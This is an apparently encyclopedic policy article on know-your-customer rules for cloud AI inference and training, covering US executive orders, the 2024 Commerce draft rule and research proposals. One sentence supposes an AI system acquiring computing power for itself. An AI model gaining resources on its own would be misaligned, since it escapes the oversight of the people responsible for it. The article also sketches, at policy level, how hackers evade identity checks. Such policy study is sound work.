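# Customer identification for cloud AI inference, and why it trails the reporting of training runs

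## Training, inference and the layers of cloud access

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to identify its customers and verify their identities. Often the business must also monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. Banks have had such duties for decades. Since 2021 the US government has tried to extend them to cloud computing, the renting out of processing power and software over the internet, at first to address foreign hacking and later to address artificial intelligence (AI). The AI proposals mostly concerned training, the computation that produces a model, and few dealt with inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Training-run reporting is a separate duty that requires developers to tell a government about the training of any model above a set size. The US federal version lapsed in January 2025.

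### Training and inference

A language model is a set of files holding billions of numbers called weights, and training finds good values for them. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, pool their results and adjust the weights. The next step cannot begin until all of them have finished, so the chips must stay synchronised for weeks or months. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes training in 2024 as using tens of thousands of specialised chips in one place, running at a fairly constant rate, with little traffic to the outside internet. Training is also expensive. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) cites an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year.

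A training run has a start, an end and a total amount of computation. Engineers measure that total in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Legislators can set a training-compute threshold, an amount above which duties apply.

During inference, the model's weights stay fixed. A user sends a prompt, the model computes a reply, and the job ends. The next request does not have to wait for that job or use the same chips, so an operator can run many copies of the model at once, called instances, in different buildings or countries, and send each request to whichever copy is free. An AI agent, a model that works through a long task by itself, does so through a chain of such requests.

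Inference computation still adds up, and a cluster large enough to train a model can afterwards run a great many instances of it. Heim and colleagues point out that inference computation rises with the number of copies running and their speed, and so, for a model capable of harm, with the risk. But inference has no natural end point at which to total the computation, and a total would not show whether the chips served one heavy user or a million light ones. Egan and Heim limited their proposal to the development of AI systems and left inference computing to later work.

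### Four ways to reach a model

Someone who wants to use a model can rent chips and run it, or buy access to it from its developer, a large cloud platform or a reseller. The companies that hold the customer's name and handle the prompts vary by route.

| Route | Who holds the customer's name | Who handles the prompts | Who has only account or usage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | The chip provider | The customer, who runs the model | The chip provider |
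| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer | Any company renting chips to the developer |
| Cloud platform, with the cloud company running the model | The cloud company | The cloud company | The developer, at most |
| Cloud platform, with the developer running the model | The cloud company | The developer | The cloud company, for the most part |
| Reseller | The reseller | Whoever runs the model, and sometimes the reseller | Any chip provider further up |

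Renting chips is called infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer chooses what software to install, which may include an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. Drawing on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies, Heim and colleagues found that the provider has the customer's name, billing address, card details, IP addresses and access times, along with the hardware ordered and the hours of use. It normally cannot inspect the customer's code or data, because providers design their systems to prevent this. Customers can fake much of the personal information but can hardly alter the record of hardware and hours, so the provider knows more reliably how much a customer used than who the customer is. How far it can infer the type of work from such records is a separate technical question. If the customer builds a chatbot on the rented chips, the provider does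 not learn who uses it.

With a hosted model service, the developer runs the model and customers send prompts through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer has access to both the account and the prompts, so it can check customers more fully. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, distinguishes between AI companies checking their users and cloud providers checking AI developers. An AI company could ask for an identity document and a statement of purpose, look for suspicious patterns in prompts and replies, and alert the police. BlueDot Impact gives the example of a request to find security holes at a bank, which is legitimate from a cybersecurity firm hired to fix them but alarming from an unknown group in North Korea. The prompt might be the same in both cases, so the company would also need to know who sent it.

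Heim and colleagues exclude services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider, though they add that their measures could help a government that wanted to regulate those services. Their analysis therefore covers the company that rents chips to a developer, but not the developer's own customers.

Large cloud companies also sell access to other firms' models, and what each company can see depends on the product. On Bedrock, the platform run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), the model's developer has no access to customers' prompts, the replies or the logs, because AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's *Data protection*. In May 2026, AWS opened a second route to Anthropic's Claude models (AWS 2026). The customer signs in with the same AWS account, but Anthropic runs the model on infrastructure it manages,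 and AWS supplies the login, access control and billing. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* presents the choice between the two routes as one about features and who operates the service. The choice also affects how a user can be traced, because on the second route Anthropic receives the prompts while AWS still handles the sign-in.

On Microsoft's platform, Foundry, Anthropic similarly operates the inference, while Microsoft provides the login, permissions and usage tracking. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists what Anthropic retains: content that its safety systems flag for review, and operational data such as identifiers, usage and billing. An identifier lets Anthropic tell one account from another, but it need not be a name, let alone a verified one.

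These arrangements changed quickly during 2026. In April AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated system, with no human review and no storage of prompts or replies. By June AWS's *Data retention* listed a setting, compulsory for certain models, that allowed AWS to keep customers' data and share it with the model's developer. The security analysts at Securosis accused AWS of breaking the promise that had led regulated companies to choose Bedrock. The October version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, on AWS's European site, describes an intermediate arrangement for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS stores all traffic for up to 30 days and its staff may review what the classifiers flag, but the developer does not receive the stored material. Some enterprise customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Any claim about who can read a cloud customer's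 prompts therefore needs to specify the product and date. Stored prompts show what an account requested, but the account may still be registered under a false name.

A reseller buys computing or model access and sells it on. The company it buys from has a contract with the reseller but may know nothing about the reseller's customers. On Bedrock, AWS makes the account holder responsible for what its end users type and emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the account, so they go to the reseller if it holds the account. AWS still processes the prompts, but those of every downstream customer arrive under the reseller's name. The reseller may see the prompts too, if the traffic passes through its servers, or it may handle only invoices. An ordinary software company that builds an app on someone else's model is in much the same position. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem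 for rented chips. Their list of possible duties for providers includes investigating, where relevant, anyone to whom the customer sublets the computing.

### How banks identify their customers

Both papers take banking as their model. The "know your customer" procedure in banking has several parts, beginning with collecting details. eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, the US rule as published in the government's online code of regulations, requires a bank to obtain four details before it opens an account: a name, a date of birth for an individual, an address and an identification number. The identification number is a taxpayer number for US customers and can be a passport number for foreigners.

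The bank then verifies the customer's identity. It may look at a passport, a driving licence or a company's articles of incorporation, or compare the customer's answers with records from a credit agency or a public database. Legally, the bank must form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, and it must have a procedure for refusing or closing the account when it cannot. It keeps the identifying details for five years after the account closes.

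A company with valid papers can still be a front, so the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, sets the ownership threshold at 25 percent, whatever the customer's risk. This check is limited because, according to the FDIC, a US bank supervisor, a bank may rely on what the company says about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast reasonable doubt on that information.

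Egan and Heim (2023) described a government register of company owners that was meant to counter the use of shell companies. It was created by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that enforces these rules. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to it and announced that it would delete what US persons had already filed. Banks lost a database they had hoped to use for their own checks, as Sanneh reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (2026). Banks must still identify owners themselves. A rule that FinCEN proposed in November 2026 would make permanent an existing relief from asking again each time the same company opens another account, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A cloud provider that copied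 the banks today would be copying a system that has lost this register.

The bank also screens the customer against government lists. The identification rule requires it to check lists of known or suspected terrorists, and the Treasury's sanctions rules apply as well.

The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open. It compares the customer's transactions with what FFIEC calls the customer risk profile, which describes what the customer does and what transactions to expect. Customers with riskier profiles face more questions, for example about the source of their money. The bank must update its information when monitoring reveals a material change, but it does not have to do so on a fixed schedule.

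When activity looks wrong, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. FinCEN's *Interagency Interpretive Guidance* warns banks that an identification programme alone will not meet their obligations on suspicious activity or sanctions. An AI company that asks for a passport at sign-up and does nothing afterwards has completed only the first steps of bank KYC.

A bank may let another financial institution carry out the identification steps for a shared customer only if a federal regulator supervises that institution, anti-money-laundering rules apply to it, and it agrees by contract to certify every year that it is carrying out those steps. A reseller of AI access is in a similar position to that institution, between the user and the company that supplies the service.

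Egan and Heim also drew less encouraging lessons from banking. US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers learned to avoid being reported for transactions above $10,000 in a day by splitting them up, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try something similar by dividing a large project into pieces below the threshold. A training run is awkward to divide because the chips have to work in step. Inference already arrives in small pieces, so a user loses very little by spreading it over ten accounts.

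### Reporting a model and identifying a customer

Governments learn from training-run reports that a developer is training a model and how much computation the work takes. Providers use KYC to learn about a person or a company, and they keep most of that information in their own files. Heim and colleagues treat the two separately for this reason. They argue that in many cases a compute provider should hold its records and release them only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant, but they see a case for reporting large training runs to the government without waiting for a request.

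President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which Heim and colleagues take as their case study, directed the government to have cloud providers both identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Egan and Heim proposed going further by tying identification itself to the size of the job, with checks starting at roughly the computation used to train GPT-4. Much of the proposal's appeal was that they expected few customers to qualify, all of them able to afford the checks. A popular hosted model, by contrast, has millions of users, most of them harmless, and no single request is large. The threshold that kept KYC inexpensive for training therefore offers little help in choosing which of these users to check.

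Good reporting of training runs does not make up for gaps in customer identification, or vice versa. A government can have a complete report on how a developer trained a model without knowing who is using it. Suppose a customer buys access from a reseller, which has an account with a cloud company, which runs a model that someone else developed. The reseller has the customer's name, which may be false. The cloud company has the prompts and the reseller's name. The developer may have reported the training run in full and still see neither the prompts nor the customer. It would still be unclear which of the three must know the customer's identity, even if the customer were running thousands of instances at once.

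## From foreign hackers to training runs, 2021 to 2023

The first US attempt to extend bank-style identification to cloud computing was aimed at foreign hackers, not AI. On 19 January 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), hackers who rent American servers often move to new ones and destroy the evidence before US officials can obtain records through legal process, and foreign resellers help them escape detection.

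Robert O'Brien, Trump's national security adviser, made the broader claim in a White House statement (2021) that abuse of rented US infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years, including the breaches of the security firm FireEye and the software company SolarWinds. The statement offers no evidence that this was true of every incident. Neither document mentions AI. Two days after the signing, a law firm's client alert, *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021), described the planned duties as "know your customer" requirements.

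Under the order, a provider would have to record a foreign customer's name, address, national identification number, email address and telephone number. It would also have to record the means and source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet address, and the IP address and time of each access to the account. Commerce could exempt providers that deterred abuse through good security practices. It could also restrict or ban accounts, including resellers' accounts, for a foreign person with a record of using US servers for hacking or supplying them to hackers. If many people in a country did so, Commerce could apply the restriction or ban to everyone there.

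The order set no minimum size. Even a free trial counted as an account, and the customer's purpose did not matter. A foreigner renting one server to run a finished model would have had to prove their identity, just like one renting ten thousand chips to train a model. But the rules would not have covered anyone located in the United States, because the order counted them as US persons. The order also covered only infrastructure as a service, which probably left out access to a ready-made model through a website or API.

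### The turn to training

Commerce had 180 days to propose the rules but took three years, publishing its draft in January 2024. In October 2023, Egan and Heim wrote that US cloud providers were still not required to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

By then policymakers' concern had shifted to Chinese companies renting advanced AI chips over the internet. The US government had restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022, but the restrictions covered only physical chips. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of the chips by anyone in China or Macau. Researchers and AI companies were also warning that future models might help people make biological weapons or automate hacking. Microsoft had publicly called for KYC rules for AI.

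Egan and Heim designed their scheme to address both the export gap and the safety concern. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access to the cloud because they thought US companies would lose business while China built its own capacity or found other suppliers. They also saw an advantage in renting out computing power, since a cloud provider can see how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled.

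Providers would apply the computation threshold by converting the chip-hours they bill each customer for into FLOP. They would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cut off any customer who reached the threshold without completing the checks. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less computing than a leading developer. The government would review the threshold regularly, and might lower it as better algorithms produced the same capability from less computation, or raise it if society became better at coping with powerful models.

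For customers above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of beneficial owners. It would ask what the computing was for, watch for use that did not fit the answer, and keep records of both refusals and approvals. One suggested warning sign was usage that looked like training when the provider would have expected deployment, or running a finished model, so the example treats deployment as the innocent explanation. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire computing for itself.

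The provider would keep most of this information and report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a government-defined "high-risk" profile. The profile might include being on a sanctions list or the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions), having strong ties to a country of concern, having unexplained funding, or requesting far more computing than leading models normally need.

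Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to read these reports and enforce the rules. It could investigate companies, order a provider to stop serving a customer, and impose penalties. The government might also pay whistleblowers. Egan and Heim acknowledged that officials would start out knowing much less than the companies they regulated. Providers could compare records to catch customers who split a project between them, but US antitrust law might restrict such exchanges between competitors.

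The paper also suggested combining the new scheme with Order 13984. Every customer renting infrastructure would get a light identity check, and only those above the threshold would face full due diligence. The lower tier would have covered people who rented chips just to run models, at least if they were foreign, but that tier depended on a rule that Commerce had not yet drafted.

### Where inference went

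In the footnote where they set inference aside, Egan and Heim add that overseeing it "might also be a future policy tool". They are less clear in another footnote, where they describe the paper's focus as computing for development "and potential large scale deployment" but add that the paper does not answer the question of inference.

The first footnote refers to an appendix in *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report on how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous. The appendix covers what cloud companies could do about models already in use. It suggests identity checks or reporting for higher-risk customers, such as new users renting more than 1,000 chips for three months. It also suggests a direct line between police and providers, registration of models used for large-scale inference, and ways to trace a harmful model back to whoever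 rented the chips. The appendix compares this with shutting down the servers behind an illegal website whose owner is anonymous.

So a proposal for checking inference customers existed before Egan and Heim published. It was only a few lines long, and it warned that registration would be hard to verify and that tracing would need more technical work. But it would have covered much smaller customers. Its threshold of a thousand chips for three months is about 90,000 chip-days. Heim and Egan later estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days, or nearly 2.9 million chip-days. With the same chips, the inference threshold would be about a thirtieth of that.

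That estimate comes from *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment submitted to the Commerce Department in December 2023. Heim and Egan recommended KYC checks for customers above a threshold and wrote that the scheme would monitor both frontier model development, meaning work on the most capable models, and "large-scale deployment". That wording covered inference, but the threshold they supported was 10^26 operations of training, which President Biden's executive order had set six weeks earlier. Their appendix on how a provider could recognise a large training run includes inference among the activities that a good indicator should ignore.

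They did want some information about smaller customers. Commerce would collect figures every six months on how much computing US providers were selling to each region. A sudden rise in small jobs from China might mean that developers were splitting up training runs, or sending minor work abroad to free their own chips for training. Even this part of the proposal was mainly meant to find hidden training, and regional totals would not identify a customer using a finished model to attack someone.

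### Why training came first

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for regulating AI through its computing. It is not independent support for the earlier proposals, because Heim and Egan were among its 19 authors and the *Deployment Corrections* appendix drew heavily on Heim's unpublished work. The paper starts from how chips differ from data and algorithms, which anyone can copy almost for free. Chips are physical objects that officials can count and owners can withhold, and one company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones.

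A large training run is easy to notice. Heim and Egan estimate that a run above 10^26 FLOP on rented chips would cost at least $350 million, and an order that size would normally involve long negotiations with the provider. Inference uses more computing in total. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that it accounted for 60 percent of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and 90 percent of the AI workload at AWS. But one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. A size threshold therefore covers nearly everyone training a leading model, but only those inference customers who run a great many copies. Sastry and colleagues thought even this could be useful, because it would show who had the largest capacity to run models.

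Large training runs were also rare. Heim and Egan counted fewer than a dozen organisations able to carry out one of that size. They contrasted this with banking, where the checks affect every customer and compliance with financial-crime rules cost institutions in the United States and Canada an estimated $56.7 billion in 2022. Identifying inference customers would be much more like banking. This gave a department with few AI specialists a good practical reason to begin with training, although the reason concerns the cost of the checks and doesn't show where harm is likely to occur.

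The argument from concentration largely applies to inference too. Although an operator can spread inference over many buildings, the same companies tend to own them. O'Brien, Ee and Williams note that most large deployments run on cloud providers' clusters, and Sastry and colleagues expected a relatively small number of data centres to hold much of the computing for both training and inference. A company checks identity when it opens an account, so it matters little which building later handles the customer's requests. Concentration stops helping once a model's weights are public or stolen, because then anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

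Providers can also measure both activities, at least in the narrow sense that they bill for chip-hours whatever the chips are doing. Researchers had found that models improve fairly predictably as training computation grows, so a large training total was a rough sign of a capable model. No comparable relationship links the amount of inference to its harm. Sastry and colleagues pointed out that some requests and users are far more dangerous than others. They also called training computation only a rough guide to capability, a doubt that grew in later years. Egan and Heim accepted that small models already raised concerns about biological weapons and hacking, and left those concerns to other safeguards.

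The strongest reason was timing. Training comes before every use of a model, so by watching it a government could learn about a dangerous model before anyone outside the developer had it. Sastry and colleagues argue that rules on deployment alone would come too late, because regulators could not find every copy of a model, especially after someone had published or stolen the weights, and because one small deployment could do enormous damage, for instance if a model designed a new pathogen and the design then spread.

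This argument is persuasive for stolen and open-weight models. It is weaker for a hosted model, because the operator knows where all its copies are running but not who is using them. The point about small deployments even supports identity checks. If a single user with modest computing can cause a disaster, a threshold based on the volume of inference will miss that user. The alternative is to identify small customers as well, as Order 13984 would have required for foreigners renting servers. An identity check can also come before the harm, since it happens before the customer starts work, though a check at sign-up will not stop a person with genuine papers and no record.

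Sastry and colleagues expected any system of rules for frontier models to include regulation of deployment, but argued that this would be inadequate by itself. Their argument explains why training rules were necessary, but it does not show that rules for inference could wait. The delay probably had more to do with what people believed about the models of 2023. Heim and Egan wrote that existing models had not yet been shown to pose national security risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions, and they chose a threshold meant to cover the next generation of models. If dangerous models did not exist yet, there was little dangerous inference to monitor, and it was more useful to know who was about to train one.

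### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 contained the four duties most relevant here (Federal Register, 2023).

| Duty | Who had to act | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report training plans, security measures, possession of model weights and safety-test results | AI developers | Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reporting began in 2024 |
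| Report the location and total power of computing clusters | Anyone acquiring, building or holding a large cluster | 10^20 FLOP per second in one data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second | Reporting began in 2024 |
| Report training runs by foreign customers | US cloud providers, with foreign resellers reporting through them | More than 10^26 FLOP, on a cluster of the size above | Draft rule only |
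| Verify the identity of foreign account holders | Foreign resellers of US cloud services, with US providers responsible for ensuring it | None | Draft rule only |

A cluster at the cluster threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold for training runs in just under 12 days. The order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by changing the number format. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above 10^26 FLOP, but they knew of one that appeared to exceed the biological threshold.

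The duties rested on two different laws. Biden required the reports from developers and cluster owners under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. These reports covered American companies. He based the cloud duties on the same emergency powers over foreign hacking that Trump had used in 2021, so they covered only foreign customers. An American who rented chips to train a large model would have had to report as a developer, but the cloud company had no duty under the order to identify or report that customer.

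Trump's 2021 order was about customers who used rented servers to attack someone, while Biden's reporting duty was about those who used them to train a model that might later help in an attack. The provider would not have had to report a foreign customer who rented the same cluster to run thousands of instances of a finished hacking model. The duty on resellers was broader. It applied to any foreign account holder, whatever the account was for, and covered nearly the same records as the 2021 order.

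Commerce had 90 days to start the developer and cluster reporting. In January 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a compulsory survey of AI companies, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. She said it would apply "every time they train a new large language model", which would cover more training runs than the order's threshold. A few days later, Carrier Management (2024) reported that the administration was about to start implementing the requirement. By the order's first anniversary, companies had told the government about their safety tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

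In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), that would have required companies to file these reports every quarter. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a company that stopped such work would have had to keep filing for seven more quarters to confirm that it had nothing new to declare.

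Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Order 14110 the same day through Executive Order 14148 (White House, letter to Congress, 2025). Compulsory reporting on training had lasted about a year, and the duties to identify and report cloud customers had never taken effect. The revocation did not affect Order 13984, so Commerce still had its 2021 instruction to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a later order on advanced AI, signed in 2026, that relies on voluntary oversight and does not require licenses.

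## The proposed rule for cloud customers, 2024

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published the draft rule that Trump had ordered three years earlier, and used the same document to carry out part of Biden's order on AI. Under the draft, US cloud providers would have to identify their foreign customers, whatever those customers used the computing for, and report to the government any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model. If a foreign customer rented chips only to run a finished model, the provider would have to identify the customer but not report the transaction.

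### Who would check whom

The text in the Federal Register defined a provider as any US person offering any IaaS product. This included US companies that resold another firm's computing, although they could adopt that firm's procedures by agreement. Commerce left out the foreign subsidiaries of US companies after commenters objected in 2021 that the order did not cover them. It refused to exempt small providers because it thought attackers could use even a small one to reach the wider network.

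Each provider would need a written customer identification program, as banks have. The provider would first have to separate foreign customers from American ones. US persons would be citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone located in the United States. The rule would not cover an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. Beneficial owners would include anyone with "substantial control" over the customer and anyone who met the 25 percent ownership threshold used in banking. A foreign hacker who registered a company in Delaware would still have to prove their identity if the company named its real owner.

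The provider would collect from foreign customers and owners the same details as in Trump's order, except the national identification number, and would also record where they would use the service from. Commerce dropped the number because public comments convinced it that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. The rule's list did not include the purpose of the account, which Egan and Heim had wanted providers to ask about.

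The provider would have to verify these details before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both, to the same "reasonable belief" standard as a bank. Commerce left the choice of documents and methods to each provider. The program would have to set out when the provider would refuse an account, what a customer could do while checks were under way, and when the provider would close an account it could not verify. Providers would also have to recheck customers' information periodically and keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

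### Resellers, exemptions and cut-offs

US providers would have been responsible for their foreign resellers. A provider could have dealt only with foreign resellers whose identification programs met the same standard, and would have had to give Commerce a copy of a reseller's program within ten days of a request. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not running the program, or was making no honest effort to prevent hacking, it would have had to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

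Every year the provider would certify to Commerce that it had reviewed and updated its own program, and it would file a similar form for each foreign reseller. The forms would list the provider's foreign resellers, its number of customers, and any foreign accounts it could not verify, with the date it would shut each one down. They would also describe the tools it used to detect hacking and large training runs. Commerce could inspect any program, order changes and ask for an audit.

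A provider could avoid the identification duties by running an approved "Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program" instead. Such a provider would watch for "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond by monitoring, suspending or closing the account. In deciding whether to grant the exemption, Commerce would consider whether the provider cooperated with police and had joined an industry group for sharing threat data. Commerce could revoke an exemption at any time, and no exemption would cover the AI reports.

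The draft also set out how Commerce would use its power under Trump's order to ban or restrict foreign accounts, either for one person or for everyone in a country. A restriction would last up to a year unless Commerce renewed it. The draft was inconsistent about timing. Commerce wrote in the introduction that a restriction would take effect 30 days after publication, but the rule itself would not require any provider to act for 180 days. That delay would give hackers ample time to move to other servers, the problem that had prompted Trump's order.

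A provider that broke the rule would face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

### Customers who only run models

| | Identification | AI training report |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Foreign | Foreign |
| Activities covered | Any use of IaaS | Transactions that could result in training a large model |
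| Minimum size | None | Technical conditions that Commerce had yet to set |
| What Commerce would receive | Yearly certificates and, on request, the written program | The customer's identity and details of the training run |
| Could Commerce exempt a provider? | Yes | No |

A provider would have to file an AI report within 15 days of a covered transaction or of learning about one. It would count as knowing about a transaction if it was aware that one was highly probable, so it could not avoid reporting by deliberately not asking. The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, and give the training run's expected start and end dates, estimated number of operations and chip type. It would also describe how the customer protected the model's weights and list any security breaches from the previous four years.

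Commerce defined training as any process in which a model learns from data using computing power. This includes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, if the resulting model meets the technical conditions, but it does not include inference. In one of Commerce's examples, a US company invests in a foreign firm and pays partly in computing credits. The US company would have to report the deal if it has reason to believe the firm will use the credits to train a large model. No report would be due if the firm instead planned to use the credits to run thousands of instances of a finished model.

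The proposed rule's reporting clause covers only training, and its enforcement clause does not mention use. But in the introduction, Commerce wrote that a provider would break the rule by failing to report a transaction that might lead to a customer "obtaining or using" a large AI model with hacking potential. "Using" would naturally include inference. Given the two clauses, the phrase looks more like loose drafting than a deliberate attempt to cover inference.

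The proposed rule would still have subjected a foreign customer who only ran models to more scrutiny than Egan and Heim's size-based checks, because its identity check had no minimum size. Investigators could later have matched an attack to an account and its access log. But the provider would not have had to notice that one customer was running a thousand copies of the same model. The provider also would not have identified the people using a customer's chatbot, because "customer" meant only whoever had the contract with the provider.

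The draft was also inconsistent about which harms counted. A model could qualify as dangerous because it might help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access) or spread disinformation, but the draft defined "malicious cyber-enabled activities" as attempts to compromise computers, networks or the information on them. A foreign customer could therefore have triggered a report by training a large propaganda model, but not by renting chips to run that model and flood social media with propaganda. Running it that way might not even have given Commerce grounds to cut off the account.

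The exemption would have widened the gap between the rules for training and those for inference. An exempt provider could have stopped identifying foreign customers who ran models, as long as it watched for abuse in other ways, but it would still have had to report those who trained them.

### Software that is "not predefined"

The rule covered hosted model services only if they met its definition of infrastructure as a service. Commerce took that definition from Trump's order. The service had to provide processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources, and the customer had to be able to "deploy and run software that is not predefined".

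The natural reading of the definition leaves out an ordinary hosted model service, because the company running the model has chosen the model and the software around it, and the customer only supplies text. The definition also says that customers typically control the operating system, storage and applications, which users of a chatbot or an API do not. The law firm Wilson Sonsini seems to have read the draft this way, telling clients in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that software companies relying on rented infrastructure would be less immediately affected. In 2021, some commenters had asked Commerce not to extend the rule to companies offering only ready-made software over the internet.

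The case for including hosted models comes mainly from Commerce's own commentary. Commerce called its definition "expansive" and wrote that it covered all services in which a customer pays for access to hardware that someone else controls. Taken literally, that would include a hosted model. Commerce also considered the definition to cover content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers, as well as proxy services and domain name resolution, which turns web addresses into numerical ones. i2Coalition, a trade group for web hosts, data centres and similar companies, objected in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that customers of such services cannot run their own software in any meaningful way. If Commerce was willing to cover those services anyway, it could have covered a model API on the same reasoning.

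The group pointed out that the draft defined neither "software" nor "predefined". It quoted a government standards document that counts a program's associated data as software, and warned that a broad reading could cover blogging platforms, email and cloud storage. On that reading, even a prompt might be software that the provider had not predefined.

The narrower reading is stronger, because the wording of a regulation normally outweighs the commentary published with it. But some hosted services allow customers to upload their own fine-tuned models, or to have a model write a program and run it on the provider's machines. In both cases the customer is arguably running software that nobody defined in advance. Such a service may therefore have fallen under the rule, even if the same company also sold a plain chatbot that probably did not.

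If the proposed rule did not cover plain hosted access, a foreigner renting one chip to run a free open-weight model would have had to prove their identity, but a foreigner sending prompts to a much more capable model through an API would not. The cloud company hosting that model would not have identified the API user either, because its customer was the model's developer. If the developer was American and had only American owners, the rule would not have applied to the developer's account.

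### What Commerce expected it to cost

Commerce estimated the rule's total cost at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would affect. The low estimate is based on 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which Commerce did not expect to sell cloud computing. Commerce allowed 20 minutes of a manager's time, or $39, for each new account. It could not estimate the benefits in dollars because it had no reliable figures on attacks that used rented servers.

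The low estimate is hard to believe because it assumes that the whole US cloud industry would check only 2,000 new foreign customers a year, 100 at each of 20 companies. The high estimate assumes about 1.8 million checks. i2Coalition also disputed the cost of each check, citing a 2022 survey in which banks reported that they spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review and took 31 to 210 days to complete it. At those prices, the checks in Commerce's high estimate would cost between $0.9 billion and $8.3 billion a year, compared with the $72 million Commerce had allowed.

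A bank's review of a client may involve much more work than a cloud company's sign-up check, so the survey probably overstates the cost. But 20 minutes would rarely be enough to trace the owners of a foreign company. Commerce also counted only accounts subject to the rule, while the industry expected to have to check Americans too.

### Objections and replies

Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Most of the industry groups supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but doubted that identity checks would stop them. They relied heavily on a September 2023 report from the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, a panel of industry executives that advises the president. The panel had concluded that making cloud companies identify foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse of US servers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind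 Trump's order.

CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) explained how hackers could get round the checks by disguising their IP addresses, stealing identities or taking over real customers' accounts. The advisory panel had warned that the market for stolen identities would grow to meet the demand. Hackers could also avoid renting servers. The association cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China that hid its attacks behind hijacked home routers and cameras. The association's members included major cloud companies that would have to pay for the checks, but its criticism is plausible for anyone who needs a single server for a few days. It is weaker for a customer who wants hundreds of AI chips for months, because hijacked routers cannot run a large model and the owner of a stolen account is likely to notice the bill.

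Commenters raised the problem of evasion in 2021, and Commerce recorded it in the 2024 proposal without rebutting it. Commerce replied more fully on other points. It proposed the exemption and programs that each provider could adapt to its own risks in response to commenters who wanted flexibility. It told those worried about European privacy law that the law either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for it.

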